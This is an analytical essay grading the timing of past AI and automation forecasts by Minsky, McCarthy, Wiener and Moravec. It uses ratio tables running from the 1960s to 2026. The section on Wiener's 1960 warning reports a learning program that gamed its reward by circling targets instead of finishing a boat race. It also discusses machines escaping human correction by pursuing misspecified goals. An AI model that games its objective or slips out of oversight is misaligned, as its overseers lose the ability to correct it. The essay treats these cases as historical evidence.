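Minsky may not have made the prediction that people quote most often against him. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (*Life*, November 1970), Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and become a genius within months. Darrach also reported that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful, and that many of them wanted to allow 15 years.

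The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the quotation when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, describes a long rebuttal and says AI researchers felt they had been the victims of "outright lies". In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

The most damaging testimony against Darrach's article concerns the robot Shakey. The article opens with an eyewitness account of Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each room, and pushing a ramp into place to reach a block. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that Darrach never saw any of this, because the laboratory was changing computers throughout his visit and demonstrated nothing. Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely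 out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions.

There are reasons to doubt the denial. Raphael and Minsky had been embarrassed in front of millions of readers and had good reason to discredit the reporter. A denial 27 years later is weak evidence, as any late recollection is. The letter from the time would be much better evidence, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy. The quotation also fits the mood of the field, if 15 years really was a common answer.

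But another passage in the article makes the quotation harder to believe. Darrach reports that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. If Minsky also thought general intelligence might take only three years, he was allowing one year to go from understanding nursery rhymes to reading Shakespeare. Minsky may have said something about fast progress that Darrach made stronger, but the wording is too doubtful to attribute to Minsky.

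Doubtful quotations can also change as people repeat them. The *Life* article has Minsky saying that if people are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage (2001) has him saying, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", and dates the remark to 1967 without giving a source. This looks like a garbled version of the *Life* remark with a ten-year deadline added.

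If the quotation counts, the predicted period ran from 1973 to 1978, and the ratio based on the later date is at least 56/8, or 7. The prediction has still not come true even on the lenient reading, because the machine has to be able to grease a car and have a fight.

| Minsky's prediction | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may surpass us (1961, hedged) | About 40 | At least 65 | At least 1.6 | At least 0.7 |
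| AI substantially solved (1967), lenient | 20–35 | 59 | 1.7–2.95 | 0.75–1.56 |
| AI substantially solved (1967), strict | 20–35 | At least 59 | At least 1.7–2.95 | At least 0.75–1.56 |
| Average human intelligence (*Life*, 1970, disputed) | 3–8 | At least 56 | At least 7 | At least 2.81 |

Minsky's main score uses only his 1967 prediction, which was too early by a factor of 1.7 to 2.95. Averaging its log error with that of the *Life* figure raises the factor to between 3.4 and 4.5, which makes him look about as overoptimistic as Simon was about chess. More than half of that larger log error comes from the single quotation in *Life* magazine.

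Minsky sounded more cautious by the early 1980s. When asked about timing in 1981, he repeated McCarthy's line that an intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years". The next year, American Heritage reports, he called AI one of the hardest problems "science has ever undertaken". In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he wrote that theoretical progress had begun to slow by the late 1970s even as useful applications spread. Each expert system could do one specialised job, but none showed what a person would call general intelligence. He later said he had shared McCarthy's caution in 1970 too, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

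### McCarthy's bet with David Levy

McCarthy bet money on one of his predictions. In 1968 he played a friendly game of chess with David Levy, the Scottish champion that year. According to the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* (1978), McCarthy said afterwards that a computer program would defeat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not.

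McCarthy split his side of the bet with their host, the British AI researcher Donald Michie. Levy bet alone, and he recalled in *The history of computer chess part 5 Levy's bet* that he was earning £895 a year, so he was risking more than half his annual income. Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, Davis, later joined the bet against Levy, and the total more than doubled, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

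The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* reprints a passage in which Levy wrote that before 1977 there "seemed to be no point" in a formal match because no program was good enough. In August 1978 he played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in Toronto. The program ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe. Levy won by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*, and collected his money.

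McCarthy's prediction is better graded on a match than on a single game, because he accepted a bet about a match. Levy finally lost a match in December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him in all four games. That was 21 years after the bet, a ratio of 2.1. Chess 4.7 had won one game in the earlier match, so if McCarthy's remark required only a single victory, it came true almost exactly on time, with a ratio of 1.

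If Levy had been in full practice, he might have kept beating programs for a little while after 1989. He had not competed seriously for more than ten years, while Deep Thought had recently played Kasparov and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, its programmers had added 30 new terms to its evaluation of positions before the match. McCarthy's ratio is about half of Simon's for chess, partly because he chose an easier opponent. Simon had predicted that a program would become world champion, and Levy was a strong player well below that level.

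### From ten years to "five to 500"

The evidence for McCarthy's boldest forecast is second-hand. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec was a teenager in 1963 and came to Stanford later, so he was probably repeating what people at the laboratory had told him. Muehlhauser still gives the claim some weight, and guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

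McCarthy described the laboratory's origins differently in the 2007 oral history. He wanted to work on computer vision, and thought that a robot picking something up would have to locate the object and represent its shape, not just tell one picture from another. That led him to robotics and a large government contract. He mentioned no ten-year goal. Documents from the time might have settled whether there was one, but McCarthy recalled an official teasing him for never submitting a quarterly progress report to the agency.

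If Moravec's account is right, the deadline for the Stanford goal was 1973. On the lenient reading, the goal took 63 years, a ratio of 6.3. On the strict reading, the ratio is at least 6.3. Like the *Life* quotation, this goal should be left out of the main score. McCarthy's strict score is 2.1 from the Levy bet alone and at least 3.6 with the Stanford goal included.

By the mid-1970s McCarthy was openly doubtful about the pace of AI research. In September 1976 he commented on a draft in which Minsky described the history of AI as steady progress. McCarthy replied that researchers had solved all the problems only in miniature, and would probably have to solve them again once they had better theories. He considered this normal for such a difficult science and no reason to be discouraged.

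A 1977 article quotes McCarthy as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported that he gave the same range for domestic robots. This famous range was probably more a stock joke about uncertainty than an estimate, since he used it for two quite different machines and Minsky remembered it as four to 400.

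If the lenient reading of human-level AI is correct, it arrived after 49 years, within McCarthy's range. If the strict reading is correct, his prediction is still open. Either way, he deserves little credit, because almost any outcome would fit a range that wide. The range's geometric midpoint is 50 years, or 2027, which looks remarkably good, but McCarthy never named that year.

| McCarthy's prediction | Reading | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
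|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program defeats Levy (1968) | Lenient: one game | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Program defeats Levy (1968) | Strict: a match | 10 | 21 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Fully intelligent machine (1963, second-hand) | Lenient | 10 | 63 | 6.3 | 2.66 |
| Fully intelligent machine (1963, second-hand) | Strict | 10 | At least 63 | At least 6.3 | At least 2.66 |
| Human-level AI (1977) | Lenient | 5–500 | 49 | Inside range | None |
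| Human-level AI (1977) | Strict | 5–500 | At least 49 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

McCarthy never doubted that people would eventually build human-level AI. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he said it was "not surprising" that the goal had proved difficult. In slides from March 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked whether anyone would ever reach it and answered, "Sure."

McCarthy made his last forecast in July 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, reports that he thought human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. Among the other 1956 participants there, Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, Trenchard More thought machines very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and Ray Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off. Because McCarthy hedged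 his forecast, it does not count toward his score. On the lenient reading, however, human-level AI arrived after 20 of his 50 years, which would make the forecast too late, with a ratio of 0.4.

McCarthy was cautious because he thought human-level AI needed new ideas, and nobody can say when someone will have one. That point has held up better than his view of where the ideas would come from. In the 2007 interview he said neural networks had repeatedly attracted money and failed to deliver. He said that learning programs mostly learned to tell things apart, and that none would learn from experience about something like secrecy. He mentioned a test problem by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which two people plan a birthday present for a third and must not discuss it in front of her. McCarthy wanted researchers to write out the necessary facts in logic. Language models now handle such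 problems easily, having learned about secrets from text that people wrote for other reasons.

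## Wiener's predictions about automation and learning machines

Wiener was more interested in what would happen to people once machines could make simple decisions, whereas McCarthy and Minsky tried to predict when machines would be intelligent. In 1949 and 1950, Wiener predicted that automatic factories would arrive within ten to twenty years and cause worse unemployment than the Depression of the 1930s. He was partly right about the factories but wrong about the unemployment.

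### Grading a forecast of consequences

A forecast of a technology's consequences has at least two parts, that the technology will arrive and that it will affect people in a certain way. Often it also includes a condition, such as a war or a government that does nothing. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each of three independent parts, the chance that all three come true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. A grader should therefore grade the parts separately and mark an effect as untested if its condition never occurred.

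Warnings need one more check, because people may act on them. If a flood warning leads a town to build a levee, the warning was not wrong just because the town stayed dry. But the grader needs evidence that people did act, and that they did enough to prevent the harm.

The grader also has to interpret the technology the same way for both parts of the prediction. Otherwise an admirer could credit Wiener with predicting the automatic factory because some machine tools became automatic, then excuse his failed prediction of a depression because no factory became fully automatic.

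### "Ten to twenty years"

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave no date for the assembly line without workers. He thought its arrival depended only on people's willingness to put as much effort into it as they had put into wartime radar. He first gave a date in a letter of August 13, 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). In it, he said he had refused a company's request for advice on automatic control, and he guessed that "a critical situation" would arise "in some ten to twenty years" under any conditions.

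Wiener used the same range in his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, giving a "rough estimate" of ten to twenty years for the new tools "to come into their own". That wording comes from the revised edition of 1954, but a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story of August 18, 1950, reprinted on the blog Afflictor, quotes the estimate three days before the first edition came out. The period therefore runs from 1950. In the book Wiener was predicting when the tools would arrive, not the social crisis he had dated in the letter, so it is easier to grade the two predictions separately.

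Wiener imagined a computer that would read photocells, thermometers and gauges, operate motors and valves, and use more sensors to check the result. He expected a small factory computer to cost no more than a few thousand dollars once manufacturers settled on a standard design. He called the problem of artificial sense organs "already effectively solved". He suggested that a drill could find its place on a car frame by detecting spots of paint, then press against smooth metal lugs for the final positioning.

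This works for rigid parts that always arrive in the same position, but it helps little with fitting carpets or wiring. Cheap computers also took longer to arrive than he expected. The PDP-8, one of the first small computers that many factories could afford, cost about $18,000 in 1965.

The prediction came true on time if we read it leniently, as requiring automatic control to be well established in the industries that suit it best. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that ten men in 1964 could make as many engine blocks as 400 men had made in 1954. Wiener also thought the prediction had come true. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the automata he had forecast "have come into their own", the phrase he had used in the prediction.

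But engine blocks were an extreme case. A fortyfold gain in ten years is about 45% a year, while Harrington's figure for the whole private economy was 3.6% a year between 1960 and 1963. According to The New York Review of Books, a mid-1960s US Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries found that computers could possibly control production in only 14 of them within the next decade. Eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

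The strict reading requires the factory Wiener described, with a car assembly line that runs without workers. Arthur Samuel (1981), who wrote the IBM checkers program, said in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that the automatic factory as Wiener had envisioned it was "still not fully realized". Car makers still employed people on their assembly lines in December 2026, and in 2023 the world's factories had only about 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, so the prediction is still open on this reading. Using the later end of Wiener's range, the ratio is at least 76/20, or 3.8.

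### Unemployment

Wiener reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He called it "perfectly clear" that the result would make the depression of the thirties seem "a pleasant joke".

The official figures show no such unemployment. US unemployment was about 25% in 1933. From 1949 to 1969, the period the letter covers, the highest annual rate was 6.8%, in 1958, and by 1969 the rate had fallen to 3.5%. Automation did put people out of work. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts the first wave of losses at more than a million factory workers, 160,000 of them members of Reuther's union. But the American labour force in 1960 was about 70 million, so even if none of the million had found other work, they would have added only about 1.4 percentage points to the unemployment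 rate.

Wiener's forecast required a very large fall in employment. If the labour force stays the same size, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 25% means that employment falls from 95 workers in every hundred to 75. For that to happen within ten years, output per worker has to grow about 2.4% a year faster than total output. In the 1960s total output grew faster than output per worker, and employment rose. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* gives the usual explanation, which is that higher productivity leaves people with more money, and they spend it on things that other people have to make. Wiener left this out of his argument, and he admitted in the book that he was no expert on the economic side.

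His warning does not seem to have prevented the crisis. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes Reuther bargaining for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers, and later calling for federal job training and aid to distressed communities. These measures were far too small to explain the difference between 25% unemployment and 5%. The public alarm of the early 1960s also cannot count as Wiener's "critical situation", because a forecaster can help cause alarm by predicting disaster.

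| Wiener's prediction | Reading | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic control comes into its own (1950) | Lenient: best-suited industries | 10–20 | About 15 | Inside range | None |
| Automatic control comes into its own (1950) | Strict: car assembly without workers | 10–20 | At least 76 | At least 3.8 | At least 1.93 |
| Unemployment crisis (1949) | Both | 10–20 | At least 77 | At least 3.85 | At least 1.94 |

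Wiener's unemployment forecast should not count towards any score for his judgement about machines, because its main error is economic. The one defence of the forecast is that, if the strict reading of the automatic factory is right, nobody has yet seen what such factories would do to employment. But on that reading, his technical forecast was too early by a factor of at least 3.8.

Wiener expected automation to come sooner in wartime. He wrote in his letter to Reuther that if soldiers' jobs had to be filled at once, large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years. In the book, he wrote that a war with a power like Russia would bring the automatic age "in full swing within less than five years". Time's *Come the Revolution* reports that he had often given this warning and that people had dismissed him as an alarmist. The Korean War began in June 1950, and American unemployment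 fell to 2.9% by 1953. This is weak evidence against the forecast in the letter. The book's forecast is untested, because Korea was a much smaller war than the one it described.

Wiener was better at predicting which kinds of work machines would enter. He said the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor" and expected it to take over cost accounting and much of the filing. Samuel later criticised him for thinking that information processing was beyond computers, but that criticism concerned a 1952 paper and does not fit the book. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a later hourglass-shaped job market in which finance and food service grew while jobs in the middle became scarcer. Wiener had expected routine judgement to lose its value, but not so much growth in low-paid service work.

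He also named some exceptions. He could not see machines replacing judgement in the corner grocery or the corner garage, and he thought that varied crops, weather and ground protected farm labourers from the full pressure of automation. The farm claim was a poor forecast of jobs, since American farm employment roughly halved between 1950 and 1970 while factory employment grew. But tractors and mechanical cotton pickers caused most of that decline by replacing muscle, and Wiener's exception applied to machines that replace judgement.

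### Chess and checkers

*Cybernetics* has a note on how to build a chess machine. The machine tries all its own moves and all the opponent's replies for two or three moves ahead, and scores the positions it reaches by checkmates, captures and similar features. It then assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it:

value of a move = lowest score the opponent can force in reply

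Suppose one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the opponent's reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, so the machine plays the second. When it looks further ahead, it alternates between its own best move and the opponent's.

Wiener said such a machine would probably beat a careless player, would almost certainly lose to a careful, proficient one, and might be as good as "the vast majority of the human race". He gave no date, but he was right about the level of play. In 1967 Greenblatt's program played like an ordinary club player, which is better than most people ever play.

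A second chess forecast is easy to credit to Wiener, but it came from his friends. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that some friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and declined to make a prediction himself because he was no chess expert. The friends were right, since Belle became the first machine to earn the title of master from the US Chess Federation in 1983, 23 years after the article. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener repeated the range and added his friends' view that chess would then stop interesting human players. That view was wrong, as Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, long after Deep Blue.

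His own claim was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Its scoring formula gave each feature of a position a weight, and it changed the weights as it learned. In Wiener's example, the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Take two invented positions that score 5, 2 and 1 on these features and 4, 4 and 2:

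old weights: 45 + 8 + 4 = 57 against 36 + 16 + 8 = 60

new weights: 50 + 6 + 2 = 58 against 40 + 12 + 4 = 56

The program used to rate the second position higher and now rates the first higher, though nobody programmed the change. Wiener conceded in 1964 that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after some practice. His general claim has held up much better than this example. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. None of its programmers could have played at that level. Wiener had said that Go would still challenge engineers after chess.

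Wiener underestimated how much machines would learn. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". He also had a "hunch" that within a decade or so computers would store data in substances related to genes. Researchers at Harvard stored a book in DNA in 2012, but ordinary computers still did not use such memory in 2026. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 4.8 if the Harvard demonstration counts and at least 6.2 if it doesn't. Because he called the prediction a hunch, it belongs with his hedged statements.

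### Machine translation

By 1964 Wiener had seen machine translations, and he thought nobody should trust them with anything important. He saw no prospect "in the predictable future" of grammatical rules good enough for machine translation. He proposed a test in which one machine translates English into Danish and an independent machine translates the Danish back into English. The result should match the original, although passing would not prove the Danish was good.

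Wiener thought the most promising approach to machine translation was a machine that learned from an expert translator. He allowed that it might eventually need the human only for "a refresher course now and then", but he called a human expert with mechanical help the best that people could hope for. He was right about the method, since the successful systems learned from human translations rather than from rules written by linguists. But he was too pessimistic about the result. Language models now translate most ordinary text without an expert's help, though a careful organisation still has someone check a contract or a treaty. Wiener wanted the same division of labour in medicine, and warned that machines making diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. He gave no date or number, so this warning is hard to grade.

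### The 1960 warning and Samuel's reply

In the 1960 article, Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine even while it was following their instructions. People control a machine by watching what happens and correcting it, but if it acts faster than they can follow, they may not know they need to switch it off. He therefore thought it essential that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. He also described a machine trained on war games that wins on points but destroys the country it was defending.

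Wiener had been making the argument for a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an unpublished 1949 essay in which he wrote that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) added that a machine able to learn would "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have.

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he said, was to believe either in magic or that human will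 is an illusion.

Wiener's argument applies even to machines without a will, so it holds although Samuel was right that his checkers program had none. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" allow for the danger, because a harmful intention can follow logically from a badly chosen goal. If "put in" covers every consequence of a program, including those its author never foresaw, Samuel's principle is true but not reassuring.

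Wiener's warning has no date, but a grader can look for cases of each thing he described. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the engineers' first attempt at a repair made the problem worse. They could act, but did not understand in time what the program was doing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

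Both cases support Wiener's account of how things go wrong, but not his forecast of how bad the result would be. Knight's software did not learn, and it failed because of an ordinary mistake in installing an update. The boat program did learn an unintended strategy, but it harmed nobody and its makers could switch it off at any time. Wiener also thought that the dominance of machines over people, which the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined in the nineteenth century, was coming "nearer and nearer". He did not say how soon it would arrive, and machines had not taken control by December 2026.

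Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel was right about unemployment, but it was too early to judge Wiener's warning about control, because very few learning machines were doing important work in 1981.

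## Moravec's predictions from computing power

Moravec published the arithmetic behind his dates, whereas Wiener gave a rough estimate of ten to twenty years without explaining it. Moravec separately predicted when affordable hardware would match the brain and when robots using that hardware would arrive. The hardware arrived sooner than he forecast in 1988 and 1998, but the robots are late.

### How much computing a brain does

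Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the brain with a PDP-10 in two ways. The first used vision. He assumed that the human visual system carries out about a thousand simple operations on each image and handles ten images of a million points every second, which makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for one of them:

10,000 operations a second × 160 seconds each = 1.6 million PDP-10s

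Moravec reduced this estimate to about 100,000 machines for vision alone, because a program could skip parts of the picture. His second method was to count neurons. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, they produce 40 trillion bits a second, roughly a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

In *Mind Children* (1988) he scaled up from the 1,000 MIPS he thought would match the retina, whose wiring biologists understood much better. He revised the estimate ten years later:

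brain (1988) = 1,000 MIPS × 10,000 = 10 million MIPS

brain (1998) = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec's estimates differed only in the multiplier he used to scale up from the retina to the brain. He recalled in 2004 that he had first used the number of neurons and later volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This doesn't quite fit his figures. He gave the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of 1,000, so the 1988 multiplier of 10,000 lies between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he used weight instead. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up.

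Moravec thought chess supported the 1998 figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so he rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

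The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised a better objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, was typical of the brain. He preferred to count neurons, which would lower the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also wrote, however, that Moravec's figure might be too small, and his alternative calculation, based on connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because the resources tissue requires depend on its volume, and evolution can produce either one large neuron or two small ones.

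This disagreement changes the predicted date less than its size suggests. The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, which is about 13 doublings. Switching from one to the other moves the date by about 13 years if affordable computing power doubles every year, or about 27 years if it doubles every two years.

### From the brain to a date

In 1976 a small computer that Moravec considered somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost a thousand dollars. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand of them, but by his estimate human equivalence required a million. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected mass-produced processors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that, which would make human equivalence possible on a million-dollar budget by 1986.

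*Mind Children* predicted that, if the historical rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In 2004 Moravec remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000, which would have been a much easier target. The book's 2010 date was for the supercomputer, although Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue has Moravec predicting human-level AI for about that year. The book expected robots with human intelligence later. Kirkus Reviews quotes Moravec's belief that they "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038.

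By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing needed tenfold, but he kept 2030 as the latest date for a home computer to reach it, because prices had started to fall faster. The amount of computing that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At one doubling a year, a 500 MIPS machine would have reached 100 million MIPS by about 2016, after between 17 and 18 doublings. He forecast the 2020s, which allowed for a considerable slowdown.

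### When the hardware arrived

MIPS counts instructions of any kind, including those that move data or choose what to do next, while FLOPS counts only arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. A graphics processor achieves a very high FLOPS figure by doing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, but it can't run an ordinary program anywhere near that fast. The FLOPS figure also depends on precision, because a chip can do many more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones.

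Moravec knew that a computer's maximum speed could be misleading. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but communication delays kept it to about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. Under the strict reading, therefore, only general-purpose instructions count. Under the lenient reading, any arithmetic operation counts, because detecting edges in an image is repetitive arithmetic, which suits a graphics processor well.

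The supercomputer Moravec predicted came early. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers and measured just over 10 trillion operations a second in late 2003. Moravec put the cost at about six million dollars. He expected the biggest supercomputers to exceed his larger 1998 figure within a decade, and IBM's BlueGene/L passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005.

Affordable machines also came early, if graphics processors count. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, released in November 2020 for $499, could do 12 trillion operations a second. That same autumn Nvidia released the RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card that could do about 119 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At list prices, a complete computer with this card cost about $1,500, close to $1,000 in 1998 money. If only 32-bit operations count, the first card to qualify was Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025. It was expensive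 at $1,999 but still came five years before Moravec's deadline.

On the strict reading, both home-computer forecasts are unresolved. A 64-core desktop processor that AMD sold for $3,990 in 2020 ran at about 2.4 million MIPS, well below even the 1988 figure.

| Forecast | Reading | Machine | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human equivalence for $1 million (1976) | Both | Virginia Tech's price per operation, 2003 | 10 | At most 27 | At most 2.7 | At most 1.43 |
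| 10 trillion operations, $10 million supercomputer (1988) | Both | Virginia Tech, 2003 | 22 | 15 | 0.68 | −0.55 |
| 10 trillion operations, $1,000 computer (1988) | Lenient | Xbox Series X, 2020 | 42 | 32 | 0.76 | −0.39 |
| 10 trillion operations, $1,000 computer (1988) | Strict | None by December 2026 | 42 | At least 38 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 100 trillion operations, supercomputer (1998) | Both | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.51 |
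| 100 trillion operations, home computer (1998) | Lenient | Computer with RTX 3080, 2020 | 32 | 22 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| 100 trillion operations, home computer (1998) | Strict | None by December 2026 | 32 | At least 28 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The 1976 row uses Moravec's standard at the time, a million PDP-10s, or about a trillion operations a second. The forecast failed partly because he expected processors to repeat the unusually steep price falls he had seen with transistor radios and pocket calculators. Had he assumed the ordinary rate of tenfold every five years, his method would have given 1991. His later forecasts used a longer price record and did not assume a sudden improvement.

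### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals in a few decades. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave a ten-year range for each of four generations of robots, and by 1999 he was using the last year of each range.

| Generation | Computing power | Expected by | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | Almost any simple chore, by following a fixed program |
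| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 2020 | Adapt to its job through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 2030 | Rehearse tasks in a simulation before doing them |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | 2040 | Reason abstractly about what it sees and does |

Moravec's predictions about chores are easier to grade than his comparisons with animals. In 1999 he said that the first generation of robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. His 1991 prediction was more ambitious and included cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, tuning up cars and weeding lawns. He also knew that customers would demand reliability. Companies had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they tolerated a machine that ran for six months between failures.

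No robot of this kind existed in 2010. The closest household product was the robot vacuum cleaner, which does one chore. Moravec's slides for a talk around 2000, *Robots*, described a vacuum cleaner for 2010 that would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dust bag. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 but didn't offer a model that did all three until the i7+ in 2018. The ratio is therefore 18/10, or 1.8, for a machine much simpler than the robot lizard.

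Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, reported the first good evidence for the lizard generation in April 2025. A wheeled robot with two arms, running the company's π0.5 model, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and made beds, though it sometimes failed. On a lenient reading, this fulfils the forecast of a robot that can do a variety of simple chores in unfamiliar places.

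The strict reading requires a machine that customers can buy and rely on for six months. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and offered to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do alone. A month later the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had worked for about eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. This is much better evidence of reliability, but it covers only a single task in a fixed place. Neither example shows a robot that can do almost any simple chore dependably. If a product has met the strict requirement since then, the ratio is about 1.8 instead of at least 1.8, which would hardly change the grade.

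Physical Intelligence also came closest to the mouse generation. In November 2025 it described robots that improved at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes by learning from their own attempts and from human corrections. On the hardest tasks, this learning more than doubled the work done per hour. Engineers carried out the training, whereas Moravec had described a robot that would gradually adapt to its owner's kitchen.

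| Robot forecast (1991) | Reading | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard generation by 2010 | Lenient | 19 | 34 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| Lizard generation by 2010 | Strict | 19 | At least 35 | At least 1.84 | At least 0.88 |
| Mouse generation by 2020 | Lenient | 29 | 34 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| Mouse generation by 2020 | Strict | 29 | At least 35 | At least 1.21 | At least 0.27 |
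| Monkey generation by 2030 | Both | 39 | At least 35 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Human generation by 2040 | Both | 49 | At least 35 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

These ratios start from 1991, when Moravec first gave 2010 as the end of the range. He repeated the date in 1999, with eight more years of evidence. Counted from 1999, the lenient ratio for the lizard generation is 26/11, or 2.4. A year later he was already wavering. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, suggested "perhaps by 2010", while the slides put universal robots at 2020. If 2020 counts as a new prediction made in 2000, its ratio is 25/20, or 1.25. Scientific American reissued its article *Rise of the Robots* in 2008 with the 2010 date unchanged.

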